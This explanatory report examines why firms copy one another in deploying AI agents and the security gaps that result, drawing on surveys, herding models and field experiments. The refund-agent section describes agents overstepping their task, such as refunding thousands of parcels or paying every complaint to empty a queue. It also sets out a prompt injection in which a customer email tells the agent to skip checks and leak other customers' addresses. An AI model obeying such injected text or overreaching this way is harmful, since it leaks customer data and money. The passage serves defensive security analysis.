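# How companies copy one another into deploying AI agents, and the security debt this leaves

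## What enterprise agents are, what controls they need and how many firms use them

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting in other systems. Companies use agents to write code, match invoices to payments, sort support requests and update customer records. These tasks require access to company data and permission to make changes, which create security problems that a chatbot that only answers questions does not.

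Many companies give AI agents access before they can limit it, record what the agents do with it, or undo the results. One explanation is that firms see rivals deploying agents, vendors and executives press them to keep up, and they deploy sooner than their own evidence would justify. On this account, early deployment leaves gaps, such as overly broad permissions or logs that nobody switched on. The gaps accumulate as security debt, which is security work a firm has postponed and still needs to do, and some of them lead to incidents. Any step in this explanation could be wrong. Firms might deploy early because agents benefit them, whatever rivals do. Early deployers might also be the most careful firms, and a gap can stay open for years without anyone being harmed.

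### A refund agent, step by step

An online shop might run an agent to read customer emails, look up accounts and issue refunds. The agent's language model only produces text, and an ordinary program does the rest. The program sends the model the shop's standing instructions (refund goods that arrive damaged, within 30 days, up to £200), the customer's email, and a list of tools with a short description of each.

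A customer emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked. The model's first output is a request, in a fixed format, to run the order lookup with the customer's address. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. From the longer text, the model produces a second request, to refund £38 on that order. The program passes this to the payment system, adds the confirmation to the text, and runs the model again, which drafts a reply for the program to send. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool request in it. Nobody at the shop wrote a rule for cracked kettles. Because the model generates each step from the text so far, the agent can handle unforeseen emails, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

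The refund agent needs access to the mailbox, the customer database and the payment service. Developers once wrote a separate connection for each system. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through MCP. The shop might run one server for its customer database, while the payment company runs another. When the agent's program starts, it requests each server's list of tools and passes it to the model. Connecting a new system can take minutes. But whoever built the server chose its tools, and a payment server that offers refunds may also offer a tool for changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The refund agent doesn't need that tool but gets it unless somebody removes it.

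Agents increasingly connect to tools that act on a system, for example by issuing a refund, rather than only looking up information. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that the number of available MCP tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Over 16 months, the share of downloads that went to tools that act rose from 27% to 65%. Among tools built by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Hobbyists download tools too, so these figures do not measure how many agents are at work inside firms.

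A company also has to decide whose credentials the agent uses. The payment system accepts any valid login or key, whether it comes from a person or a program. The quickest way to launch is to give the agent the login of the employee who set it up, or a key that several other programs already share. With the employee's login, the agent can do everything the employee can, and the payment records attribute the agent's refunds to the employee. It takes longer to create a separate identity for the agent and decide what it may do.

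### How the agent does damage, with an attacker and without

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose an email to the shop complains of a damaged parcel, then tells the support system that the refund policy changed this morning, so it should skip the order check, pay in full, and include the last five customers' addresses in its reply for verification. The model receives the shop's instructions and the email as one run of text. Developers can label which part is which, and AI companies train their models to give the shop's instructions priority, so crude attempts often fail. But this training only makes the model less likely to obey the attacker, who can try a new wording by sending another email.

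The attacker needs no stolen password or malicious software because the agent already has the necessary access. The text could arrive in an email, an attached invoice, the delivery notes on an order, or the description of a tool on a third-party MCP server. The harm depends on the agent's tools. This agent can look up strangers' addresses and send them out, whereas a chatbot without tools would just give a foolish answer.

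An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The payment service might process a refund but time out before confirming it, so the agent tries again and the customer gets the money twice. A faulty stock update might mark 4,000 parcels as lost, and the agent would refund them all overnight, as instructed. Or a manager might tell the agent to clear the complaints backlog by Friday, and it might pay everyone because that is the fastest way to empty the queue. A human clerk could make any of these mistakes, but more slowly, and would probably ask somebody long before issuing 4,000 refunds.

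### The controls the refund agent should have

A control is any measure that limits, records or reverses what an agent does. One control, least privilege, is an old rule of computer security that gives a user or program only the access its task needs. A reasonable set of controls for the shop's agent looks like this.

| Control | What it means for the refund agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
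| Named owner | One person in customer support answers for the agent and can switch it off | An agent that runs on after its builder has left, with nobody to call when it goes wrong |
| Inventory entry | A line in a company register giving the agent's purpose and the systems it reaches | Shadow agents, which run without the security team's knowledge or approval |
| Its own identity | A separate login that no person or other program uses | Confusion over who did what, and having to lock out an employee to stop a program |
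| Least privilege | Access to the order in question; refunds up to £200, to the original card only | A false or mistaken instruction reaching payout accounts or other customers' data |
| Logs | A record of each email read, each tool request and each result | Losses that nobody notices or can trace |
| Human approval | A clerk confirms any refund above £100, and all refunds after the fiftieth in an hour | One large loss, or a long run of small ones |
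| Tested rollback | A rehearsed way to cancel pending refunds and restore altered records | A brief error turning into a permanent one |

Least privilege is the strongest of these controls against the malicious email, because the payment system enforces the limit and will refuse a £5,000 refund even if the email has completely misled the model. The £200 ceiling in the agent's written instructions offers no such guarantee, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead. Companies that write their limits only into the instructions are relying on the model to enforce them.

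Logs do not prevent bad refunds, but they can help somebody notice a series of them sooner. Rollback can restore a record in the shop's own database, but it does almost nothing for an email full of addresses that has already been sent. Human approval matters most for actions like that email, though a clerk who sees 300 requests a day soon confirms them without reading.

All seven controls take time or labour. Approval steps use up some of the labour the agent was supposed to save, and narrowing permissions takes days during which the agent isn't live. A firm in a hurry will be tempted to launch first and add the controls afterwards. Each control that a deployed agent should have and lacks is a control gap, so a firm that launches an agent on an employee's login, without logs or a rehearsed rollback, starts with three. The count is crude, because a missing inventory entry is less dangerous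 than an unlimited refund permission, but it allows comparison between firms.

### How many firms use agents

The official statistics with the best samples count firms that use AI of any kind, so estimates of agent use have to come from surveys with weaker samples. The largest official survey, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, samples about 1.2 million businesses and contacts each one every twelve weeks. The Bureau added a supplement on AI between November 2025 and early 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%.

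*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

Later survey waves show steady growth in AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use between 17% and 20% from December to May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's tabulation of the Census releases, gives national rates of 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November. Those two figures are not strictly comparable, because between those dates the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"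 in its question to comply with an executive order. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys up to October and found rates of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

None of these headline rates measures the use of agents separately. The Census question used in 2025 and most of 2026 mentioned "virtual agents" only as one example of AI, alongside voice recognition, so both the shop with the refund agent and a plumber who drafts quotes with a chatbot could answer yes.

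France comes closer. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, used a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms from early 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, and a quarter of those used a category that combines coding tools, AI agents and similar products. That is about 17% of firms of this size, but the share using agents must be lower, since the category includes firms that use only a coding tool. In Britain, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a government survey of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, found much lower use. According to Aktagon's summary, *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The survey is about eighteen months old, and the field has changed a good deal since.

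Surveys that lean towards large companies give very different results. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. It defines agents as AI systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". In organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller ones the share stayed at about 22%. Use within individual functions was still narrow. The share of respondents reporting scaled agents was highest in IT, at 12%.

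Most of the gap between 18% and nearly 90% comes from who was surveyed. According to *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), 36% of the McKinsey survey's 1,719 respondents work at billion-dollar organisations. In the US, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the Census figure of 18% with a survey of executives taken at almost the same time, which implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up about 90% of the Census sample but 38% of the executive one. The executive survey also weights by employment, and the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more staff employ 56% of workers. The two figures can both be right, because the Census figure is the share of firms that use AI and the executive survey's figure is the share of workers employed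 at such firms.

Question wording explains some of the remaining difference between surveys. Until November 2025 the Census asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and when it widened the question to any business function, reported use among manufacturers more than doubled. The Census also asks only about the previous two weeks, while other surveys cover longer periods. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers in its region said they had used AI in the previous six months. Among firms using AI, the median share of workers who used it was only 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing.

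Surveys find much lower adoption when they ask about depth of use. A European Central Bank study, as described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), found some use of AI in about 70% of euro area firms and significant use in 7%. Only a minority of large companies use AI deeply, too. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) rated America's largest listed companies on a common scale and found that 21% had AI deeply integrated or in production use in 2025, up from 5% in 2022. Much of what large companies bought was not agents. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own business customers, found that their output had grown sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and that nearly all of it came from ChatGPT and other non-agentic use.

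In 2026, agents with real permissions were probably still used by only a minority of companies, mainly large ones. The number of large companies scaling them was rising fast. These companies also hold the most customer data, so their control gaps are the first to worry about.

Allen suggests that the figures may also be high because senior leaders now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, as proof of efficiency. A few years ago, they might have kept quiet about it for security reasons. Allen says this explanation needs research. If Allen is right, executives who read that nine in ten companies use AI and conclude that their own firm is behind are partly responding to other executives' wish not to look behind.

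## Why firms copy one another

An executive who reads that nine in ten companies use AI might deploy an agent because the figure looks like evidence that agents work, or because they fear looking slow to the board or losing customers to a faster rival. Deploying an agent for any of these reasons is imitative adoption, which means adopting a technology because others have, not because of one's own evidence of its value. Economists and sociologists have modelled each motive separately, and their models differ on what would stop the copying.

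### Treating rivals' choices as evidence

In an informational cascade, each chooser rationally ignores private evidence and follows those who chose earlier. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. Firms decide one after another whether to adopt a product that is worthwhile either for all of them or for none, with even odds at the outset. Each firm has one piece of private evidence, such as a short trial of an agent, which is right more often than not. It also sees what every earlier firm chose, but not how their trials went. A firm that finds the odds even tosses a coin.

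Suppose trials are right 60% of the time and agents really are worth adopting. The first firm has only its own trial, so it follows the result. If the first firm adopted and the second firm's trial also went well, the second adopts. If the second firm's trial went badly, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. The chance that both firms adopt is therefore 36% (two good trials) plus 12% (a good trial, a bad trial and a coin toss for adoption), or 48%. By the same reasoning, both reject 28% of the time, and they split 24% of the time.

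The third firm can be the first to ignore its own evidence. Suppose the first two firms adopted agents and the third firm's own trial went badly. Two adoptions happen 48% of the time if agents are worth it and 28% of the time if they aren't. A bad trial happens 40% of the time if they are and 60% if they aren't. Multiplying gives 0.192 against 0.168, so the probability that agents are worth it is still about 53%, and the firm adopts. It would also have adopted after a good trial. The fourth firm can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third firm's choice and is in the same position, as is every later firm. If the first two firms make different choices, the third decides as if it were the first.

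| Firms that have chosen | Locked onto the right choice | Locked onto the wrong choice | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 34.7% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 36.8% | 0.1% |

In the long run, firms settle on the wrong choice in about 37% of sequences. A single firm relying on its own trial would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching everyone else barely helps. A simple majority vote among 101 such trials would be right about 98% of the time, but firms see only each other's choices, not the trial results, and after the first few those choices add no information.

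Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, using the example of two neighbouring restaurants. Of 100 diners, 99 have private reasons to think restaurant B is better, but the one who prefers A arrives first, and general opinion leans very slightly towards A. The second diner's information favours B and cancels out the first's, so the second relies on general opinion and also chooses A. Everyone else follows. Banerjee pointed out that each diner who joins the queue slightly harms those behind by withholding information that would have helped them. Everyone might do better if the first few diners could not see one another.

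Unlike these diners, firms can talk to each other, although a vendor's success story is not candid enough to solve the problem. Firms can also start small. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one, because the size of a commitment reveals how strong the evidence behind it was. That would help if firms could see how much their rivals had committed, but a press release about a new agent usually looks the same whether the agent handles ten emails a day or ten thousand.

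Cascades are easy to break because they rest on the evidence of the first few firms, however many follow. One piece of public evidence, even if slightly weaker than a single firm's trial, is enough to make the next firm rely on its own judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated the effect of occasional public evidence when private signals were right 75% of the time. Without it, 81% of sequences had settled on the right choice by the thousandth chooser. The share rose to 86% with an average of one public release per thousand choosers, and to 98% with ten.

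One such reversal happened in a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None of them grew it in 1945, and 60% did in 1947. By 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

### Protecting a reputation

The person who decides to deploy an agent is usually a manager spending the owners' money. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their standing in the job market may mimic other managers' investments, ignoring substantial private information. In their model, some managers are smart and get useful signals, others get noise, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. Employers judge managers by how their decisions turn out. The model assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, so when an investment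 fails, employers are more likely to blame bad luck rather than incompetence if other managers made the same investment.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the result in *Herd Behavior and Investment* doesn't depend on these shared mistakes, except in one special case, although Scharfstein and Stein had believed it did. Suppose everyone initially thinks there is a 55% chance that agents will pay off. The first manager gets a good signal and deploys. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels out the first and returns the estimate to 55%. Deploying is still more likely than holding back to look right in hindsight, so the second manager deploys too, even if the two managers' signals have nothing in common.

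This can happen even when deploying is a bad bet for the owners. If success earns the firm £1 million and failure costs £2 million, a 55% chance of success means an average loss of £350,000. The manager deploys anyway, because in the model a manager's reputation depends on how often they are right, not on how much their mistakes cost. This incentive is especially bad for decisions about agents, because security losses are often rare and large. If new research showed that a hijacked agent could cost £5 million instead of £2 million, the manager's decision wouldn't change. Real managers sometimes lose their jobs over a large breach, so the model exaggerates, but probably not by much when the breach would come years later, under a different manager.

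A strong reputation should make managers less inclined to herd, because they trust their own information more and are better protected if things go badly. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (2025) modelled this and tested it by comparing stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The results were broadly consistent with the prediction. However, anybody can check an analyst's forecast within months, whereas few boards could say a year later whether declining to deploy an agent had been the right decision.

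### Keeping up with rivals

Sometimes a firm gains more from adopting a technology when its rivals adopt it too, which economists call strategic complementarity. The firm then has a reason to copy them even if it infers nothing about the technology from their choices and has no one to impress.

Suppose that running an agent costs an online shop £100,000 a year and saves £80,000 in wages. While customers everywhere expect to wait two days for a reply, answering in a minute wins no extra trade, so the shop would lose £20,000 a year by deploying the agent. Then a rival launches an agent, customers get used to quick replies, and a shop without an agent loses £50,000 of trade a year. Deploying one still loses the shop £20,000, but that is £30,000 less than it would lose without one. If both shops deploy, each is £20,000 a year worse off than if neither had, but either would lose another £30,000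 a year by stopping alone.

The rival's launch also makes security work more expensive. Before the launch, the shop could have spent three months narrowing the agent's permissions without losing business. Now the same three months would cost it £7,500, a quarter of that £30,000 a year. The shop's managers might be right to deploy the agent and still feel pressure to skip the controls.

Public evidence that the agent saves less than people thought can end a cascade, but it would not necessarily end this kind of copying, because both shops in the example already know they are losing money. Copying stops if the rival withdraws, if customers stop caring about speed, or if a rule binds both shops at once. A rule requiring every shop to complete the same permission review before launch would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of doing the review.

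But rivalry doesn't always push firms to adopt. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) notes that some economic models assume the opposite, that each adopter's return falls as more firms adopt. If the first shop to answer customers within a minute wins all the impatient ones, the second has less to gain from matching it. Which assumption fits AI agents is an empirical question and probably varies by industry.

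### Looking normal

Sociologists have put more weight on legitimacy, meaning whether customers, regulators and investors regard an organisation as properly run. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, as when a large retailer requires its suppliers to accept orders from its AI purchasing agent. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same ideas about good practice and carry them from one employer to the next.

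What a firm knows about the technology it copies differs a lot with the kind of pressure it faces. A supplier under coercive pressure may know that the purchasing agent is useless and still use it until the retailer drops the requirement. A firm under mimetic pressure doesn't know what works, and better evidence could change its mind. Tingling and Parent, who study how firms choose technology, argue that imitation may override a firm's own evaluation of a product. Under normative pressure, firms keep copying for as long as the profession's idea of good practice lasts.

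Reis and Pinheiro (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *Institutional Theory (IT) and Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)* and conclude that regulatory compliance, industry benchmarks and imitation of competitors all influence adoption. Their essay is theoretical, so it can't show how much each contributes.

*Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, 1993) combines the fear of looking odd and the fear of falling behind in one mathematical model. The fear of falling behind arises because a firm doesn't know whether an innovation is profitable. It worries that if many competitors adopt the innovation and do well, its own performance will end up below average, so it adopts as insurance. This pressure grows with the number of adopters, and each firm has a threshold, the amount of pressure needed to overcome its reluctance.

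Small differences in these thresholds can decide how far a bandwagon goes. In a group of ten firms, the first might adopt without any encouragement, the second once one other firm has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten end up adopting. If the second firm instead waits for two others, only the first adopts, because nobody else's threshold is met. Somebody comparing the two groups might conclude that the first was full of enthusiasts and the second full of sceptics, although nine of the ten firms are identical.

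In their 1999 paper, the same two researchers let firms learn about earlier adopters' bad experiences, and bandwagons still happened. This conflicts with the cascade model, in which a little bad news is enough to stop the copying. The results differ because the firms copy for different reasons. Firms that follow others because others seem well informed will stop when better information arrives, but those that fear being the odd one out may hear that agents disappoint and deploy them anyway. Whether a well-publicised agent failure would slow adoption therefore depends on firms' motives, and most firms probably have several.

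### What an adoption curve can show

The pattern of adoption over time does not reveal how much firms are copying one another. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who popularised the study of how innovations spread, divided adopters by timing into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). These shares come from cutting a bell curve of adoption dates at one and two standard deviations from the average. They are shares of the firms that eventually adopt, so nobody can assign a firm to a category until adoption is complete. The 40% of large companies that told McKinsey they were scaling agents in 2026 reach well into the early majority if every large company eventually does so, but most of the way through the late majority if only half do.

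The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a formula in 1969 to predict sales of household goods such as refrigerators and televisions. If *F(t)* is the share of eventual adopters that have adopted by time *t*, the chance that a remaining firm adopts in the next short period is

*p* + *qF(t)*

where *p* is the influence of everything other than earlier adopters, such as advertising or a firm's own analysis, and *q* is the influence of those who have already adopted. If *q* is zero, the same fraction of the remaining firms adopts each year, so the number of new adopters is highest at the start and declines from there. If *q* is much larger than *p*, adoption starts slowly, accelerates as the number of adopters grows, and slows when few firms are left, which gives the familiar S-shaped curve.

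With *p* at 0.02 a year and *q* at 0.4, about two in every hundred firms adopt in the first year. Once half have adopted, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.22 a year, of which 0.20 comes from copying. Over the whole process, copying accounts for about 85% of adoptions, and adoption is fastest after about seven years.

The standard objection is that a common shock can produce the same curve without any copying. Suppose the savings from an agent vary between firms in a bell curve, and the price of agents falls by the same amount each year. Each firm buys when the price drops below its own savings. A few firms with a lot to gain buy early, most buy in the middle, and a few buy late, so the total number of buyers follows an S-curve. Bass's formula would fit it closely and give a high *q*. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson describe economic models that work in roughly this way, where each firm adopts once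 changes in costs or returns make it worthwhile.

The objection that firms may be responding to the same event, not copying one another, is serious for AI agents because the shocks are large and reach every firm at once. When an AI company releases a model that handles refunds much more reliably, thousands of firms may deploy it within months, each for its own good reasons. Researchers who study financial markets also have difficulty telling the two apart, and *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) examines, among other subjects, how well existing studies have identified herding.

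Looking at which firms adopt a practice can help show whether they are copying one another. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson describe a study by Rumelt of large companies that reorganised into separate divisions, a structure meant for companies with many different products. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the companies that reorganised tended to be the diversified ones. After that the link disappeared, as one would expect if early adopters had needed the structure and later ones were copying them. This isn't conclusive, because later adopters might have had other good reasons. Researchers could similarly check whether the firms deploying agents now have as much repetitive work as the firms that went first. They could also tell some firms what their rivals are doing, leave others uninformed, and compare what the two groups do.

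### Copying the agent without its controls

The theories so far explain why a firm might deploy an agent too early, but not why it would deploy one without controls. One possible reason is that firms can see their rivals' agents but mostly can't see their rivals' controls. This is an inference from the theories and isn't tested in the papers that propose them.

A shop that launches a refund agent announces it. Customers notice the quick replies, and the vendor may publish a case study naming the shop. Nobody outside the shop can see that the agent has its own login, can't refund more than £200 and hands large refunds to a clerk. The shop keeps these controls quiet because revealing, for example, that refunds below £100 need no approval would invite fraud. Rivals therefore see the launch but not the controls, even if the launch took one day and the controls took four months.

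In the cascade model, the early firms' choices are at least evidence about the same thing later firms are deciding on. Here, the first shop may have evidence that an agent with limits, logs and approval steps is worth having. The second shop takes this as evidence for agents in general, deploys one without those controls, and gets something less valuable and more dangerous. Imitators can therefore be wrong even if the first shop was right. The New Mexico growers had a similar problem, because they could see the yield in a neighbour's field but not how the corn tasted.

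Reputation and rivalry would work the same way. A manager gets credit for a launch that the board can see, and customers reward fast replies whether or not anybody logs them. Firms also change what they copy. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) propose that as practices spread, they vary in fidelity (how closely each adopter follows the original) and extensiveness (how far it takes the practice). An agent copied without its approval step and given access to more systems would have low fidelity and high extensiveness, which is the worst combination for security.

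Organisations have sometimes copied controls too. ISO 9000 is a family of quality management standards, and complying with it largely means writing down procedures, keeping records and letting outsiders inspect them. It nevertheless spread to a very large number of firms. *Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process*, a study of how firms took up the standard, sets out the institutional argument that managers who are unsure about a new practice look at who else has adopted it, so the number and prestige of early adopters influence whether others follow. ISO 9000 had an advantage over a refund limit, because an outside auditor issues a certificate that the firm can print on its brochures, so rivals can see it and customers can ask for it.

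Controls can also spread because a powerful organization requires them. The large card companies make merchants that handle card numbers follow a common security standard, and merchants comply because they want to accept cards, whether or not they can see what other shops do. DiMaggio and Powell call this coercive pressure. Normative pressure could also help, since security engineers who change jobs bring along their idea of what a properly limited agent looks like. A firm that copies a rival from the outside probably picks up only the controls whose effects it can see, unless it also hires the rival's staff or answers to the same auditors.

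Firms can copy a visible mark, such as a certificate, without the substance behind it. As Reis and Pinheiro recount, Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to meet society's expectations, and not only because the structures work. A firm might obtain a certificate for its agents by writing a policy on human approval, while the clerk who approves requests clicks through 300 of them a day. Certified firms would then have more control gaps than their paperwork shows.

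The strongest objection to inferring security debt from imitation is that a firm can copy the decision to deploy an agent and still deploy it carefully. In 2004 the information systems researchers Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller distinguished mindful innovation with information technology, in which a firm reasons from facts about its own organisation, from mindless innovation, in which it shows no sign of having done so. A firm could adopt an agent purely because its rival has one, then be mindful about how it does so, asking which records the agent needs and who will switch it off. If many firms behave like this, imitation leads to early adoption without much security debt.

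Whether they do depends partly on time, because a firm racing its rival is short of the attention that mindfulness requires. It also depends on how much of the work a firm can copy. The £200 limit suits a shop that sells kettles, but a shop that sells sofas would need a different one. Least privilege in particular depends on a firm's own systems and tasks, so a firm that could read all of its rival's settings would save some effort but still have to do most of the work itself.

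## What experiments and surveys show about copying in AI adoption

If firms copy one another, a firm that learns its rivals have adopted a technology should become more likely to adopt it too. Adoption figures alone are a poor test of this, so since 2024 economists have run experiments within large surveys of firms. They tell a random selection of the firms how many of their competitors use AI, tell the rest nothing, and compare the two groups. A better model or a lower price reaches both groups equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

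### Italian firms and their rivals' robots

Cullen, Faia and colleagues ran such an experiment inside the Bank of Italy's annual business survey in early 2025 (*The Innovation Race*, 2025). About 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees answered the relevant questions. Each firm first guessed what share of companies of its size and sector were using robots or AI. The researchers then gave half the firms a figure from the previous year's survey, which ranged from 13% for larger hotels and restaurants to 61% for larger firms in a mixed category of other manufacturers. Finally, every firm forecast how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and gave its own plans for robots, predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data) and generative AI.

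In the uninformed group, firms' guesses about AI adoption averaged 24.6 percentage points below the survey's figure, and 93% of firms guessed too low by at least 2.5 points. Part of that gap may exist because firms were guessing the share of current users, while the survey's figure also counted firms that expected to adopt by the end of 2024.

The firms that saw the figure only partly believed it. They forecast that 27.4% of their competitors would be using robots or AI in 2027, compared with 19.3% among firms that didn't see it. The figures they saw averaged roughly 38%, so they still expected fewer adopters in 2027 than the survey had counted for 2024. Cullen and colleagues estimate that firms put about a quarter of the weight on the new figure and three-quarters on their old guess.

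Even so, the news changed their plans for robots. Of the informed firms, 44.3% intended to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the uninformed firms, a difference of 6.7 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. The effect was 11.2 points among the firms whose guesses were furthest off and 3.4 points among the rest. This is the pattern one would expect if the information was responsible, but the sample is too small to be sure that the two effects differ.

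The researchers also estimated a slope, which is how much a firm's own plans change for each extra percentage point of adoption it expects from competitors. The estimate for robots was 0.704. At that slope, if hearing the true adoption figure leads a firm to expect 10 points more adoption among its rivals, the firm becomes about 7 points likelier to plan on robots.

In the experiment, plans to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Cullen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove firms ignore their rivals' use of AI. With a sample of this size, they can't rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI, which would be larger than the effect they found for robots, or up to 5.1 points for generative AI.

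The researchers offer two explanations for the weaker effect on AI adoption. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. And most firms that use AI are still experimenting with it, whereas most firms that use robots use them extensively, so a rival's robots may look like a more urgent threat than a rival's AI trial. The effect may also be weaker because the researchers gave each firm one combined figure for robots and AI. A manufacturer that reads that 59% of its peers use "robots or AI" may well think mainly of robots.

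### AI spending in twelve EU countries

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran a second experiment only on AI. They used a European Central Bank and European Commission survey, conducted mostly by telephone, and analysed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries at the end of 2025. Interviewers gave half the firms two figures: the share of similar firms in their own country that had invested in AI by June 2025, and the same share for Germany, France and Italy together. Some of these "true" figures were shaky because the researchers calculated them separately for each combination of country, sector and size, and the smallest group had three firms.

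Interviewers in this experiment asked what percentage of its total investment over the next twelve months the firm expected to put into AI. The headline slope of 0.570 means that when a firm expects one more percentage point of its domestic peers to invest in AI, the share of its own investment it expects to put into AI rises by 0.570 percentage points. The slope doesn't measure a change in the likelihood of adopting AI.

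The uninformed firms' average answer was 8.33%, or about €83,000 for AI at a firm that invests €1 million a year. The informed firms, which had heard two numbers on the telephone, averaged 10.13%, or about €101,000. The difference is substantial, and chance alone would produce one this large less than one time in a thousand.

Beliefs about Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect on spending. The estimate was slightly negative, at −0.224, which affects how reliable the 0.570 estimate for domestic peers is. Informed firms raised their forecast for domestic peers by 4.3 points and for the three big countries by 3.3 points. The statistical model splits the extra 1.8 points of AI spending into a larger positive effect of the first change and a smaller negative effect of the second. If news about foreign firms really has no effect, the domestic slope is nearer 0.4 (1.8 divided by 4.3).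 Firms still respond to their domestic peers, but perhaps less strongly than 0.570 implies.

Baumann and colleagues also tested for an effect on whether firms planned to spend anything on AI. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because around three-quarters of the firms already expected to spend something. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Neither found a clear effect on whether firms plan to use AI, but the EU experiment found one on how much they plan to spend. That money could pay for more agents or for staff who limit what the agents can do, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

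Both experiments recorded only intentions. A respondent who has just heard that competitors are ahead may give a more ambitious answer than the firm will act on, or the answer the interviewer seems to want. Cullen and colleagues think their respondents were unlikely to be trying to please the interviewer, since they would have had as much reason to exaggerate about AI as about robots. The trial's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* in the AEA RCT Registry, includes a plan to ask some of the Italian firms a year later what they had done.

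### What German firms did a year later

The German experiment followed firms over time. In the trial registration, *Firms' AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2024) planned to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. One would hear nothing, one would hear about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and one would hear how many firms in its own industry had adopted AI a year earlier.

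Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that the information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity, but no less uncertain about it. A year later, these changed beliefs had led to more AI adoption, but only in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This makes sense, because information shouldn't change what a firm does if the person who reads it can't act on it.

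After hearing how many others in their industry used AI, firms that already used it cut their prices, and firms that had not yet adopted it became more optimistic about their business.

### Fear of falling behind, or learning from others

In theory, a firm may follow its rivals because it fears losing customers to them or because it takes their choices as evidence that the technology works.

Cullen et al. and Baumann et al. tried to separate fear of falling behind from learning by comparing markets. A monopolist has no competitors to fall behind, but it can still learn from firms elsewhere. If fear drives the copying, firms should respond more strongly to others' adoption where competition is tougher.

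| Group of firms | Italy: slope for robots | EU: slope for AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated markets | 0.567 | 0.803 (unreliable) |
| More concentrated markets | 0.734 | 0.418 |
| Smaller firms | 0.929 | 0.835 (unreliable) |
| Larger firms | 0.358 | 0.430 |

*Smaller and larger refer to market share in Italy and to annual sales in the EU experiment.*

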